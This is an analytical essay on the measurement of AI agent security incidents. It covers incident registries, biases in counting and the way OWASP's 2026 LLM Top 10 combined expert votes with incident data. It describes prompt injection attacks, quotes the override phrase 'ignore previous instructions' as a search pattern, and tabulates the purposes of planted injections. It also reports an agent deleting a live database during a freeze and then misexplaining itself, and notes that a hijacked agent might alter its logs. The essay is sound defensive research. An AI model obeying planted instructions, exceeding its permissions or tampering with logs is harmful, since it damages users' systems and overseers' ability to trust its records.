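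The software then removes duplicates. It merges two entries if they share a CVE number, a source-database identifier or a web address, or if they have similar titles and fall within a year of each other. Merging also works in chains, so if one entry shares a CVE number with a second, and the second shares a web address with a third, all three become one incident. This catches duplicates that a direct comparison would miss, but it could also combine separate events that cite the same round-up article.

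The opposite error is counting one event twice, which can happen when two accounts of it have different links, different titles and no common identifier. The AI Incident Database lists five articles about Replit. One has a headline about a deleted codebase, and another has a headline about a wiped production database and 4,000 invented users. A program that compares titles could easily treat them as separate events. The dataset can avoid this by importing the AI Incident Database's single incident instead of the articles, but an event that appears only on blogs has no such shared identifier.

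When merged entries have different severity ratings, the dataset keeps the highest. This is sensible for a team that wants to avoid missing a serious flaw, but it makes widely reported events look worse. If each source independently has a 20% chance of rating an event as critical, an event covered by five sources has a 67% chance of getting a critical rating. Merging also keeps every class label from every source, so a famous event tends to count towards more classes than an obscure one.

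The June 2026 announcement of *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* describes the 7,725 entries as "real-world and research incidents". Each entry has a field for its quality tier (curated, reviewed or auto), which the announcement doesn't define. Another field separates real-world events from research, red-team findings and vulnerability disclosures. Users can therefore filter the data, and a security team looking for examples of every known attack may well prefer a collection this broad. But the unfiltered total is a poor measure of how often attacks happen.

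*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) plots the growth of AI incidents, using the OECD monitor for the total and the labels in Guilherme Jr's dataset to pick out incidents involving agents. The curves therefore depend on choices made by the people who compiled the data, as well as on the incidents that occurred.

### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues built a narrower collection and checked it by hand. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, vulnerability advisories, researchers' blogs, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. Software flagged possible duplicates, and a human curator reviewed each one. Merging the duplicates removed 115 candidates and left 487 records.

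The compilers add an event to the registry only if they can retrieve a source and quote a passage from it that establishes what happened. They set aside another 52 leads that lacked such support. They also exclude deepfakes, biased outputs and most text-only jailbreaks (prompts that get a chatbot to break its rules), because these don't involve the tools, permissions or other features specific to agents.

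One record can represent an event, a campaign, a joint advisory or a single vulnerability. The Replit deletion is one record, and so is a campaign that spreads hundreds of malicious packages. Later exploitation of a disclosed vulnerability gets its own record only if it has a separate source and raises a separate question of harm. A ranking by number of records therefore does not reflect how many people each event affected.

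Unlike most compilers, Kumar and colleagues record how an event became public separately from whether it did harm.

| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild: someone observed an actual attack or attempt | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Safety failure: the agent did or nearly did harm without an attacker | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure: someone reported a flaw in a released product | 199 | 2 | 1% |
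| Research demonstration: researchers showed that an attack works | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All records | 487 | 184 | 38% |

Responsible disclosures are the largest group of records but include the fewest realised harms. A collection that recorded only the total for each class of attack would hide this difference and rank a flaw that someone found and reported as equal to a deleted database.

How an event became public usually indicates whether it did harm, but 28 of the 487 records are exceptions. Eighteen of these are attacks in the wild with no realised harm. One of the others is a research demonstration in which code under an attacker's control ran on the machines of 16 people who had not consented.

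Kumar and colleagues base their main results on the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. This excludes cases where a person acted on an AI's output or where the AI was only a target, as well as most cases involving physical systems such as robots. Realised harm is recorded in 81 of the 336 (24%).

One curator labelled all 487 records, and a second person checked them with the curator's labels visible. This can catch mistakes, but it doesn't show whether two people working separately would have agreed, so Kumar and colleagues report no measure of agreement. They mark 113 records where it is debatable whether the agent acted. Among records in which an agent acted, the share with realised harm is 33% under their labels, but could range from 27% to 42% depending on how one resolves the debatable cases. Their employer sells security products for agents, which they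 disclose as a conflict of interest.

The registry also labels its records with entries from OWASP's Agentic list, but Kumar and colleagues advise against using it to check the list's order. The 451 records within the list's scope have 964 labels, an average of just over two each, and 175 records got their labels only from automatic rules. Some of those rules derive a label from other fields in the record. A count of labels would therefore partly measure how broadly the compilers wrote the rules.

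### How the mix of records changes the result

The overall share of 38% depends mostly on how many harmless disclosures the registry contains, so it does not measure the chance that an agent incident does harm. It can change even if agents become no more or less dangerous. If researchers had published 100 responsible disclosures instead of 199, and one of these had involved realised harm instead of two, the registry would have 388 records, 183 of them with realised harm, and the share would be 47%. If researchers had published 200 more than the actual 199, with no realised harm in the additional disclosures, the share would be 27%.

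A few prolific publishers can have the same effect. The security blog Embrace the Red is the first source for 75 of the 336 records in the main population, and none of the 75 involves realised harm. Without them, the share of records that involve realised harm rises from 24% to 31%. Without the ten largest publishers, it rises to 40%, or 67 of 166 records. Kumar and colleagues do not treat these as corrected figures, since leaving out the most active researchers is no fairer than including them.

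This dependence on publishers also makes the 24% less precise than it looks. If each record were an independent observation, the usual statistical range would be 20% to 29%. When Kumar and colleagues instead grouped records from the same website, the range widened to 15% to 38%. Even the wider range describes only uncertainty within this collection and doesn't cover events that nobody published.

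The mix of records can also make autonomy appear to cause more harm than it does. Among the 336 records, realised harm occurs in 8% of cases with assistants that take little independent action and in 54% of cases with fully autonomous agents. But only 7 of the 83 assistant records are attacks in the wild or safety failures, compared with 33 of the 59 for fully autonomous agents. Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares in the full catalogue as if every level of autonomy had the same mix of disclosure types, and got 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous agents. The recalculation relies on small groups, so it doesn't prove that autonomy is harmless, but most of the original gap could come from differences in how incidents involving each kind of system are reported.

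Classes of attack can differ in the same way. Imagine that prompt injection and accidental deletion each harmed 20 companies in a year. Researchers also published 180 harmless demonstrations of prompt injection, while only five near misses with deletion became public. The two classes are equal by number of companies harmed, but prompt injection ranks first by number of records (200 to 25), and deletion ranks first by share of records with realised harm (80% to 10%).

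Counting only realised harms removes most of this effect, and anyone ranking threats by past damage should count this way. However, a newly discovered flaw then gets no weight until someone exploits it. Listing demonstrations in a separate column keeps a record of such flaws without counting them as harms.

### Counts without a denominator

Even a list of realised harms cannot be turned into a rate without a denominator, such as the number of tasks agents carried out or outside pages they read. Neither the registry nor genai-incidents includes such a number.

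Suppose that agents worldwide read a billion web pages and install a million components in a year, and that the pages cause 30 incidents and the components cause three. Web pages cause ten times as many incidents, but installing a component is 100 times as likely to cause one as reading a page. A government interested in the total number of incidents could rank web pages first. A company that installs many components and reads few pages needs the rates, so that it can estimate its own risk by multiplying them by the number of pages it reads and components it installs.

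Trends in incident counts also need to be measured against how much agents are used. If recorded incidents double in a year while the use of agents triples, the risk per use has fallen by a third, but a chart of yearly incidents would show only the rise. The same applies to comparisons between vendors, because a vendor with more customers will probably have more incidents even if its product is safer. Kumar and colleagues rule out using their registry to calculate rates, rank vendors or estimate how well defences work.

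Older fields have this problem too. Kumar and colleagues mention NASA's voluntary system for reporting aviation safety problems. NASA merges multiple reports of the same event but warns that the data can't show how often such events happen overall. Airlines do have good independent records of how many flights take place, but nobody publishes comparable figures for the tasks that AI agents carry out.

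### Events that never become records

The number of recorded incidents also depends on how many become public:

recorded incidents = successful attacks and accidents × P(someone notices) × P(disclosure, given that someone notices)

Suppose that 1,000 deletions and 1,000 silent leaks occur in a year, and that victims notice 800 of the deletions and disclose 200, but notice only 100 of the leaks and disclose 10. The databases would contain only the disclosed incidents, so deletions would appear 20 times as common as leaks.

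Some kinds of incident are especially likely to go unrecorded. Companies have little reason to publicise a failure that they can fix quietly. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that fear of exposing intellectual property can also lead to under-reporting. An attack that builds up slowly, for example through a series of small changes to an agent's memory, may escape notice until the logs have been deleted. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, which may not be long enough. A hijacked agent might also alter its own logs.

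According to Kumar and colleagues, successful defences also rarely appear in the records because people seldom report them, and vendors with well-developed disclosure programmes look worse because they publish more. The registry's compilers searched in English, so they probably found fewer events from non-English-speaking countries. For 390 of their 487 records, the sources give no information on how safeguards performed.

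Victims may not know that an AI system was involved. For example, a person whose data leaks from a company's agent may learn only that the company had a breach. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) analysed 499 publicly reported incidents and found that most of them harmed people who had not interacted with the system. According to the paper, its data are probably not representative.

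Kumar and colleagues reject estimating the number of missing incidents by comparing sources, because their sources overlap and are not random samples. Biologists use a similar method to count the fish in a lake. Suppose they catch and mark 100 fish, then later catch another 100 and find that 50 have marks. If both catches are random, the lake has about 200 fish. With incidents, journalists repeat what researchers publish and databases copy from journalists, so the overlap is larger than chance would produce and the estimate would usually be too low. The estimate would also leave out incidents that companies keep secret, since these have no chance of appearing in any source.

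A low count can therefore mean that a kind of attack is rare or that it stays hidden, and incident records can't show which. There is some evidence for rarity. Pustozerova and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 which found that attackers mostly preferred cheap and reliable methods, such as phishing and stolen passwords, to sophisticated attacks tuned against a particular model. But this finding doesn't extend to all attacks on agents, because many need only a few lines of ordinary text. Agents have also become much more common since those studies.

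Mandatory reporting would help, but existing rules cover only part of the problem. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, note that nuclear power, aviation and healthcare all have incident reporting, but no similar system yet operates widely for AI. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that this duty depends on harm. So if an attacker takes control of an agent but someone stops it before it does damage, the provider has nothing to report under this article. The EU has also postponed its main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

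### What agent-specific reports would add

Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts from universities and industry to work out what a report on a compromised agent should contain. They argue that a single input and output may be enough to describe a simpler AI system's failure, but an agent's failure can develop over many steps, tools and stored notes. Many of their proposed fields would help an analyst classify an incident.

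| Proposed fields | What they could help to establish |
|---|---|
| Data the agent read and wrote, with its origin | Whether a hostile instruction came from a new web page or from a note already in memory |
| Tools available, and tools the agent actually used | Whether the agent had more power than its task required |
| Autonomy allowed by design, and autonomy at the time | Whether a person approved the harmful action |
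| The agent's identity, and who delegated the task | Whose permissions the agent used |
| Messages between agents | Where in a group the problem began |

The Replit case shows the value of such information. Public accounts rely heavily on Lemkin's posts, which include the agent's statement that it had panicked. A language model's explanation of its behaviour is weak evidence of what caused that behaviour. A full log would show which commands the agent ran and whether the freeze was a technical block or only an instruction. If it was only an instruction, the agent still had permission to change the live database, which strengthens the case for calling the deletion excessive agency.

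Detailed reports also carry risks because they can contain personal data, passwords or trade secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone might attack a company just to force it to disclose such material. They suggest that standard reports use categories instead of free text, with each category broad enough to contain a sufficient number of incidents. Broad categories help protect reporters' privacy, but a security team deciding where to put its defences would prefer narrow ones. Pustozerova and colleagues leave open which fields should be compulsory. They cite European aviation, which removes identifying details from reports and avoids punishing reporters, as evidence that compulsory reporting can work alongside protection for those who report.

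None of the proposed fields counts runs where nothing went wrong. Calculating an incident rate would also require companies to publish how many tasks their agents carried out, or how many outside pages and messages those agents read. These totals are much less sensitive than a full attack log, and companies could report them even in years without an incident.

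## How OWASP combines expert votes with incident counts

OWASP made its first two LLM lists entirely by expert vote. For the August 2026 edition, it gave votes about three-quarters of the weight and counts of recorded incidents the rest. Voters put prompt injection first, and it is first on the published list, though it would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. How well it deserves first place depends on how OWASP combined the vote and incident rankings, and on why so few recorded incidents count as prompt injection.

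### The lists made by voting alone

According to OWASP's account of the 2023 list, nearly 500 people joined the project and more than 125 of them took an active part. They spent a month proposing vulnerabilities and wrote up 43 distinct threats. Several rounds of voting cut these to ten, and small teams then revised each entry before a public review. The voters had few real cases to go on. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the risks were purely theoretical at the time. Prompt injection then seemed comparable to SQL injection, which careful developers can largely avoid, but Wilson now regards prompt injection as unavoidable.

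Similar proposals can split the vote. Suppose 60 of 100 voters think some form of prompt injection is the biggest threat and 40 choose supply-chain compromise. If the ballot lists three versions of prompt injection and the 60 divide evenly between them, each version gets 20 votes and supply-chain compromise wins. Repeated rounds help because voters can regroup after the weaker versions drop out. For the 2025 edition, OWASP's organisers also merged contributors' overlapping nominations before members voted. This avoids splitting the vote but gives influence to the organisers who decide what to merge.

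The method of counting ballots can also change the ranking. For example, 45 of 100 voters might rank prompt injection first, disclosure second and excessive agency third. Another 30 might rank disclosure first, excessive agency second and injection third, and the last 25 might rank excessive agency first, disclosure second and injection third. Injection wins on first choices, with 45 votes to 30 for disclosure and 25 for excessive agency. But if each first place earns two points and each second place earns one, disclosure wins with 130 points, ahead of injection with 90 and excessive agency with 80. Points favour a class that most voters rank fairly high, even when another class has more first-place votes.

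Between the first two editions, votes alone moved sensitive information disclosure from sixth to second and output handling from second to fifth. Without a systematic record of incidents to compare with the votes, readers could not tell how much of this came from changes in the threats rather than in the voters or their opinions.

### The 2026 edition

For the 2026 edition, the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It then built programs to classify these records, 6,639 of which had enough detail to sort. Wilson told ReversingLabs that this was the first time the project had had enough data to influence its decisions. Cyber Security News reports weights of roughly 75% for the vote and 25% for the incidents. The project leads defended this split to Help Net Security, saying that the list is "a consensus product" and that one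 noisy year of data should not overturn practitioners' judgment.

*GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, the broad collection described earlier, has 7,725 records, close to the number in OWASP's corpus, but that doesn't establish that OWASP used it. The collection draws on several harm databases and includes entries from testing tools, and neither feature matches the public descriptions of OWASP's corpus.

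The classifiers left out 1,075 records, or 14% of the total. There must have been at least 11 classes, since prompt injection would have fallen outside the top ten on incidents alone. If the 6,639 sorted records were spread evenly over 11 classes, each would have about 600, so the records left out could easily change the order. They would bias the ranking if they were not a random sample, and they may not be. A short entry in a vulnerability register may describe what went wrong without explaining how the attacker got in. Attacks defined by their entry point would then be especially hard to identify.

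OWASP (2026) credits "hundreds of AI security experts" in its announcement, but doesn't say how many people voted or how it chose them. Neither the announcement nor the accounts by Help Net Security, Invicti and ReversingLabs give a formula for combining votes with incidents or an error rate for the classifiers. The error rate matters because mistakes may not cancel out. Suppose 600 records concern injection and 1,000 concern disclosure. If the classifier assigns half the injection records to disclosure because their text mentions leaked data, the counts will be 300 for injection and 1,300 for disclosure.

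The table combines the ranks given by Invicti with what the published accounts report about votes and incidents.

| Entry (2026 name) | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | Change | Votes and incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 0 | First by vote, outside the top ten by incidents |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | 0 | Close agreement |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | +3 | Both favoured a rise |
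| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | −1 | Not reported |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | −1 | Not reported |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | +4 | Voters drove the rise |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | +2 | Near the bottom by vote, near the top by incidents |
| Hidden context exposure | 7 | 8 | −1 | Not reported |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 | −1 | Not reported |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | −5 | Not reported |

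Six of the ten entries are in the same order relative to each other as in 2025: prompt injection, disclosure, supply chain, poisoning, hidden context and embeddings. Three others rose past some of them, and output handling fell to last place. Supply chain and poisoning each dropped one place only because excessive agency overtook them. Unbounded consumption climbed the most, although Invicti says excessive agency did.

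Advait Patel, a security engineer who leads another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that output handling fell because everything above it became more urgent, not because it became safer. The ranks can't confirm this, because a lower score for output handling would explain the fall just as well. Hidden context and embeddings also overtook output handling, so for Patel to be right, even these two must have become more urgent. Output handling had also already dropped three places when OWASP relied only on votes.

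A change in rank since 2025 also doesn't measure the effect of the incident data. Misinformation rose two places to seventh, but the 2026 voters may have placed it anywhere near the bottom. If they put it tenth, the incident data moved it up three places. To show that effect, OWASP would need to publish the 2026 ranking by votes alone next to the final one.

### Testing the combining rule

The simplest way to combine two rankings is to average each entry's ranks, using the stated weights. Prompt injection was first by vote and 11th at best by incidents, so its average would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Invicti describes disclosure as the one entry where votes and incidents fully agreed. If it was second or third in both rankings, its average would be 2 or 3, which would place it ahead of prompt injection.

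If disclosure was fourth in both rankings, averaging ranks could still produce the published order, but the classes that voters put second and third would have to finish behind it. The second-place class would need to rank 11th or lower by incidents, and the third-place class eighth or lower. That is possible but would be quite a coincidence, so OWASP probably used something other than a plain average of ranks.

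A weighted average of scores could keep prompt injection first if it won the vote by a large margin. Suppose votes and incidents are each scored from 0 to 100, with weights of 75% and 25%. If prompt injection scores 95 in the vote and 5 on incidents, its combined score is 72.5. Disclosure would beat it with 75 by scoring 80 in the vote and 60 on incidents, but would fall behind with 67.5 if its vote score were only 70. At these weights, a one-point lead in the vote offsets a three-point deficit on incidents.

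This rule would also fit Invicti's remark that misinformation had the widest gap between votes and incidents. Measured in ranks, the gap for prompt injection is at least ten places, so misinformation's would have to be larger, for example from 12th to first. The remark makes more sense if it refers to scores, though Invicti may have meant it loosely.

Another possibility is that OWASP adjusted the ranking by tiers. Help Net Security and ReversingLabs both report that the incident data could move an entry by "a tier" when it diverged sharply from the votes. If OWASP first divided the voters' ranking into top, middle and bottom tiers, the data could have moved misinformation from the bottom tier to the middle one, which might include seventh place. But the same rule should have moved prompt injection down a tier, and it stayed first.

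The project leads may also have made an exception for prompt injection. OWASP attributes the low number of recorded injections to a "defence effect", which Invicti calls the main reason that prompt injection stays on top despite the data. If the leads adjusted the result for this effect, incidents counted for less than a quarter in that entry. But ReversingLabs reports that the 75/25 weighting determines every position on the list. If so, the defence effect played no part in the ranking.

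Even under a score rule, a 25% weight may not give incidents a quarter of the influence. If voters give every class between 60 and 80 points, the weighted vote scores can differ by at most 15 points. If incident scores range from 0 to 100, the weighted incident scores can differ by up to 25 points, so they would often determine the order despite their smaller weight.

The scale used to convert incident counts into scores also affects the result. If the largest class has 2,000 records and prompt injection has 50, a proportional scale gives them 100 and 2.5 points. A logarithmic scale, which compresses large differences, gives them 100 and about 51. After weighting, the gap between them would be about 24 points on the proportional scale and about 12 on the logarithmic scale.

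The two rankings measure different things. Help Net Security describes the vote as being about which risks matter most, and voters can interpret "matter" as they like. Patel says the vote measures what worries practitioners, while incident data shows what has caused real harm. However, vulnerability databases also contain flaws that nobody has exploited. The two sources also overlap, because voters read about public incidents, which then influence the result through both the votes and the data.

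### Why few recorded incidents involve prompt injection

OWASP argues that defences keep the count of prompt injection incidents low. In the passage quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, it writes that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". If this is right, teams that relaxed their defences because the count was low would soon see more incidents.

The count could also be low for other reasons. Attackers may seldom try prompt injection, or victims may keep successful attacks secret. The databases OWASP searched may not cover those attacks, or the classifiers may file them under the damage they caused. The invented figures below show how each explanation could account for the same 50 records of prompt injection.

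| Explanation | Attempts | Successes | Made public | In the databases | Labelled injection | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defences | 100,000 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | The same attacks succeed far more often against undefended agents |
| Few attempts | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | Pages and messages that agents read seldom contain hostile instructions |
| Under-reporting | 10,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 50 | Companies' confidential records contain many more injections |
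| Database scope | 10,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 50 | 50 | Vendors' notices and researchers' reports describe many injections that the databases lack |
| Labelling by consequence | 10,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 50 | Relabelling the same records by entry point finds many more |

If defences are strong or attempts are few, there are only 100 successful attacks. Under the other three explanations there are 1,000, and prompt injection is doing much more damage than the count suggests. All five explanations can be partly true at once.

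The defence effect is hard to reconcile with what else OWASP and its supporters say about prompt injection. The project leads tell developers to assume that someone will fool the model. Wilson says attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Jason Soroko of Sectigo, a security company, told ReversingLabs that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, so every protection makes an attack less likely to succeed but cannot rule it out. If defences are this weak, they seem unlikely to keep the most important threat out of the top ten.

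Both claims can be true if most of the protection comes from the software around the model. An attacker may fool the model into trying to send a private file that the agent has no permission to open. The attempt then fails, so nobody loses anything or files a report. If this version of the defence effect is right, companies' logs should contain many failed actions that began with a successful injection, and agents with broad permissions should have more recorded incidents than restricted agents exposed to the same content.

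Invicti says that instructions hidden in images, audio or video are a growing and mostly undefended route of attack. These attacks offer another way to test whether defences explain the low incident count. If defences do explain it, they should succeed more often than injections in text, and so produce more incidents per attempt. If these attacks are just as rare in the records, a lack of attempts or of reports becomes a better explanation, since few defences are in place to stop them.

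Correcting only the prompt injection count for the effect of defences would favour that entry over disclosure and supply chain. Companies spend money protecting sensitive data and checking software components, so their defences presumably lower those counts too. And if a low count means that defences work while a high count means that damage is happening, no count could be evidence against a high rank. Justifying an adjustment therefore requires evidence from outside the incident record, such as the success rate of attacks on undefended agents.

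Labelling by consequence fits the reported pattern at least as well. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a guide for Taiwanese developers, describes the list's diagram, which groups entries into rings of entry points, amplifiers and impacts. Broken outlines mark entries that belong to more than one ring, and all four amplifiers have them. Excessive agency, for example, can also be an entry point if someone has compromised a tool that the agent uses. A classifier that must choose one label for such an attack has several defensible options, as the EchoLeak case showed.

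If the classifiers tended to label incidents by their visible damage, impacts would have high counts and entry points low ones. Disclosure and misinformation, which are impacts, did have high counts, and prompt injection, which is an entry point, had a low one. The counts for the other two entry points, supply chain and data and model poisoning, would make this a stronger test. If they are also unusually low, the labelling is probably the cause. If only prompt injection is low, the cause is more likely something specific to injection, such as strong defences.

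This explanation is also the easiest to check, because OWASP already has the records. Two people could independently read a few hundred of them, including many labelled as disclosure or excessive agency, and record how each incident began and what damage it did. They would need to mark records that lack information about how the attack began, since those attacks may still have involved injection.

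The choice of databases is probably part of the reason. A vulnerability register lists flaws in particular products, so when an agent obeys a hostile web page, a new entry appears only if someone traces the event to such a flaw and reports it. A harm database mostly records damage that became public. An injection that a company notices and stops would appear in neither. Researchers could measure how many injections the choice of databases leaves out by searching a sample of sources that OWASP didn't use and counting those missing from its corpus. To measure under-reporting, they would need access to the private records of companies chosen at random, since companies that volunteer may be unusually careful or open.

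Even if the defence effect is real, how much it should affect the ranking depends on the decision the ranking is meant to inform. Suppose a company would lose $1 million a year to prompt injection without any defences, and loses $20,000 with its current ones. The larger loss is a reason to keep paying for those defences, but further defences could save at most $20,000 a year. The company may do better to spend its next dollar on a class of threat that costs it $100,000 a year and has no defences, even though prompt injection would be more dangerous if neither had any. "Most critical" could refer to the danger without defences or to the remaining loss, and a list based on the first should rank prompt injection higher than a list based on the second.

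### Misinformation

Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data. Invicti calls this the dangerous kind of disagreement, because teams may be neglecting a common problem. Mend.io, another security vendor, suggests that practitioners think mainly about attackers, while many recorded failures occurred because the model was wrong and a person or program relied on its output.

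This account of the voters is plausible, since someone whose job is to stop intruders may regard a false answer as a quality problem for another department. But Mend.io also concludes that failures without an attacker are the most expensive, which does not follow from the reported data because OWASP counted records. A thousand wrong answers that each waste an hour may cost less than one stolen database.

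The high rank may also depend on how many records came from the harm database. Suppose that 2% of vulnerability records and half of harm records concern misinformation. A corpus of 6,000 vulnerability records and 600 harm records would contain 420 cases of misinformation. A corpus of the same size with 5,000 vulnerability records and 1,600 harm records would contain 900. Misinformation could therefore rank quite differently in the two, even though the threat is the same. OWASP could check for this by ranking the classes separately within each database. If misinformation is near the top only in the harm database, its combined rank depends mostly on the share of records taken from each database.

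The rise of excessive agency has stronger support because both votes and incidents backed it. Larry Maccherone, the founder of the software company Lumenize, objected to ReversingLabs that restricting an AI system also limits its ability to find and repair its own faults. His objection is mainly to the remedy, since agents with too much power could be causing many losses even if restricting them has drawbacks.

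### Who votes, and who benefits

OWASP's project has a LinkedIn group with more than 30,000 members, but the group's size is little evidence of who voted. People who volunteer for a security project probably know more about attacks than the average developer, and they may also worry about attacks more. Many volunteers could overlook the same threats, so a larger vote wouldn't necessarily correct the error.

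The votes are also not independent. If 200 voters have all read the same report of a striking attack, their agreement is weaker evidence than 200 separate investigations would be. Earlier lists may also influence later votes. Prompt injection has been first in every edition, so teams train for it, vendors build products against it and researchers look for it, which keeps it in the minds of the next voters. An organiser could test for this by showing half the voters the previous ranking and giving the other half the entries in random order.

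Despite these problems, expert votes can contain information that public data lacks. A practitioner who blocks injections every week has seen attempts that aren't in any database. Someone bound by a confidentiality agreement can't publish a client's incident but can take it into account when voting. Using only the incident data would discard this knowledge and, because the data is so uneven, would probably make the ranking worse.

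Many of the people with this knowledge work for companies that sell security products. OWASP's announcement lists Wilson as chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, a security company. In the same announcement, OWASP welcomes F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo as sponsors and includes comments from several supporters. One of them, Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, praises the rise of excessive agency in the ranking and says that it "tells enterprises where to start".

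None of this shows that anyone bought a place on the list. OWASP announced the new sponsors about a month after it released the ranking, and the vendors' interests conflict. A company that sells filters for hostile prompts benefits when prompt injection is ranked first, but the list's main advice is to limit what a model can do if an attack succeeds, and that advice is better for companies that sell access controls. The supply chain entry fell one place even though many vendors sell products for checking software components.

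A shared interest could still affect close results even if voters are honest, since people tend to build products for the problems they consider important. If voters rate threats from 1 to 10 and a fifth of them rate one threat two points higher than they otherwise would, its average rises by 0.4, enough to move it above an entry that was 0.3 ahead.

OWASP has dealt with such a complaint before. A draft of its 2017 list of web application risks included an entry on insufficient protection against attacks. Waratek, itself a security vendor, objected that the lack of a particular product or process is not a vulnerability. It argued that vendors should provide data and insight but shouldn't lead the project if they appear to benefit. OWASP left the entry out of the final list. For the LLM list, publishing the voters' employers and recalculating the ranking without vendors' employees would show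 how much their votes affected it. If the order hardly changed, that would be evidence in the vendors' favour.

### The Agentic list

OWASP's public descriptions show no such numerical procedure for the Agentic list. OWASP says it developed the list with more than 100 researchers, practitioners and other experts, but its announcement gives no weights for votes or incidents.

OWASP uses incidents mainly to illustrate entries, such as EchoLeak for goal hijack, ranked first, and the Replit deletion for rogue agents, ranked tenth. These examples make it more credible that each entry describes a real threat, but they don't explain the order. EchoLeak harmed no known customer, while the Replit deletion did real harm. A ranking by realised harm could still put goal hijack first, but it would need many more cases than one per entry.

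The 2026 LLM data can't fill this gap directly because OWASP sorted those records into the LLM list's categories. A record labelled "excessive agency" might belong under tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, or rogue agents on the Agentic list, so someone would have to reread the records to reclassify them.

### The web list's alternative

OWASP has combined data and opinion for longer in its list of web application risks. *OWASP's Top 10 2017 Methodology and Data* reports more than 40 data submissions. OWASP could use those from 23 contributors, which covered about 114,000 applications. The contributors, mostly firms that test software, reported weaknesses they had found, whether or not anyone had exploited them.

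These data include the number of applications tested, so they can be used to calculate the share of applications that have each weakness. In 2017, the larger contributors supplied both the number of times they had found each weakness and the number of applications that had it at least once. Suppose testers examine 1,000 applications and find one weakness 50 times in each of 100 applications, and another once in each of 400. The first weakness has more findings, 5,000 to 400, but the second affects 40% of the applications, compared with 10% for the first. Counting applications prevents a tool that reports every instance from dominating the result. OWASP adopted this method for the 2017 edition so that it could compare data from different kinds of testing.

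The web list also keeps votes and data separate. In 2017 and 2021, OWASP chose eight of the ten entries from the data and the other two from a survey of practitioners. The survey was meant to catch threats that might be missing from the data because testers couldn't yet detect them reliably. The LLM project instead combines votes and data in every entry's score.

This difference could greatly affect prompt injection's rank. In the 2021 survey for the web list, practitioners' first choice was server-side request forgery, an attack that makes a server send requests on the attacker's behalf. It was uncommon in the data, so OWASP included it because of the survey and ranked it tenth. In 2026, prompt injection also came first in the vote but had a low count. Under the web list's method, it would probably have been included as one of the survey's two choices, but it might well have ranked near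 the bottom.

That wouldn't necessarily have been a better ranking. Reserving places shows readers which entries depend on opinion, but the survey then affects only those places. A class that came third in the survey and just missed the list on data would be left out. More data wouldn't remove the need for judgment either. In *OWASP Top 10 lists are art not science*, Miessler describes the lists as the work of a few experts with limited data and a spreadsheet. He thinks the results are usually good, but that OWASP should be more open about how it reaches them. He would also like the project to use evidence of what works for attackers, which the LLM list has begun to do.

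The web project has been more open about its data. OWASP published the raw data and analysis for the 2017 list. Before the list was final, an outsider analysed the preliminary figures and posted his findings on a blog, according to his account published by Contrast Security. The project's new leaders saw that he had gone further than anyone else and asked him to join them.

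## Attack attempts observed outside the laboratory

OWASP claims that strong defences keep the number of recorded prompt injections low, which is known as the defence effect. This would mean that attackers try often and seldom succeed. Incident databases can't test this because people rarely report failed attempts. Researchers have therefore looked for attempts directly, by searching web pages for instructions aimed at AI systems, setting up decoy servers, and inspecting the registries developers install components from.

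### Instructions planted on web pages

Common Crawl is a public archive that stores copies of billions of web pages each month. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of its October 2025 collection, or 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites or servers). They looked for 3,963 phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions" and its variants, and reviewed the matches to remove tutorials, news articles and other pages that only discuss prompt injection. Of the 27,860 matches, 12,075 were injections. These were on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts, or about one in every 124,000 pages searched.

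Khodayari and colleagues found another 3,312 injections through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for servers and devices on the internet. They looked only for servers that matched their phrases, so these cases don't help to estimate how common injections are. The table shows the main purposes of all 15,387 injections, some of which have more than one.

| Purpose of the injection | Injections | Hosts |
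|---|---|---|
| Make the AI produce garbage, such as random numbers | 8,469 | 1,840 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose AI bots, for example by making them include a certain word | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the AI's instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, person or website | 1,521 | 139 |
| Run harmful commands, such as deleting files or a database | 157 | 24 |
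| Reveal secrets or the operator's hidden instructions | 13 | 10 |

The malicious share depends on whether the first row counts as malicious. Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption, promotion and theft as offensive, and these make up 58% to 68% of the injections, depending on how much the labels overlap. But a site owner who tells AI systems to print random numbers may only want to spoil copies of the site. In the Common Crawl sample, site operators wrote 81% of the injections and commenters wrote 2%. If only the last two rows count, at most 170 injections, or 1.1%, are malicious.

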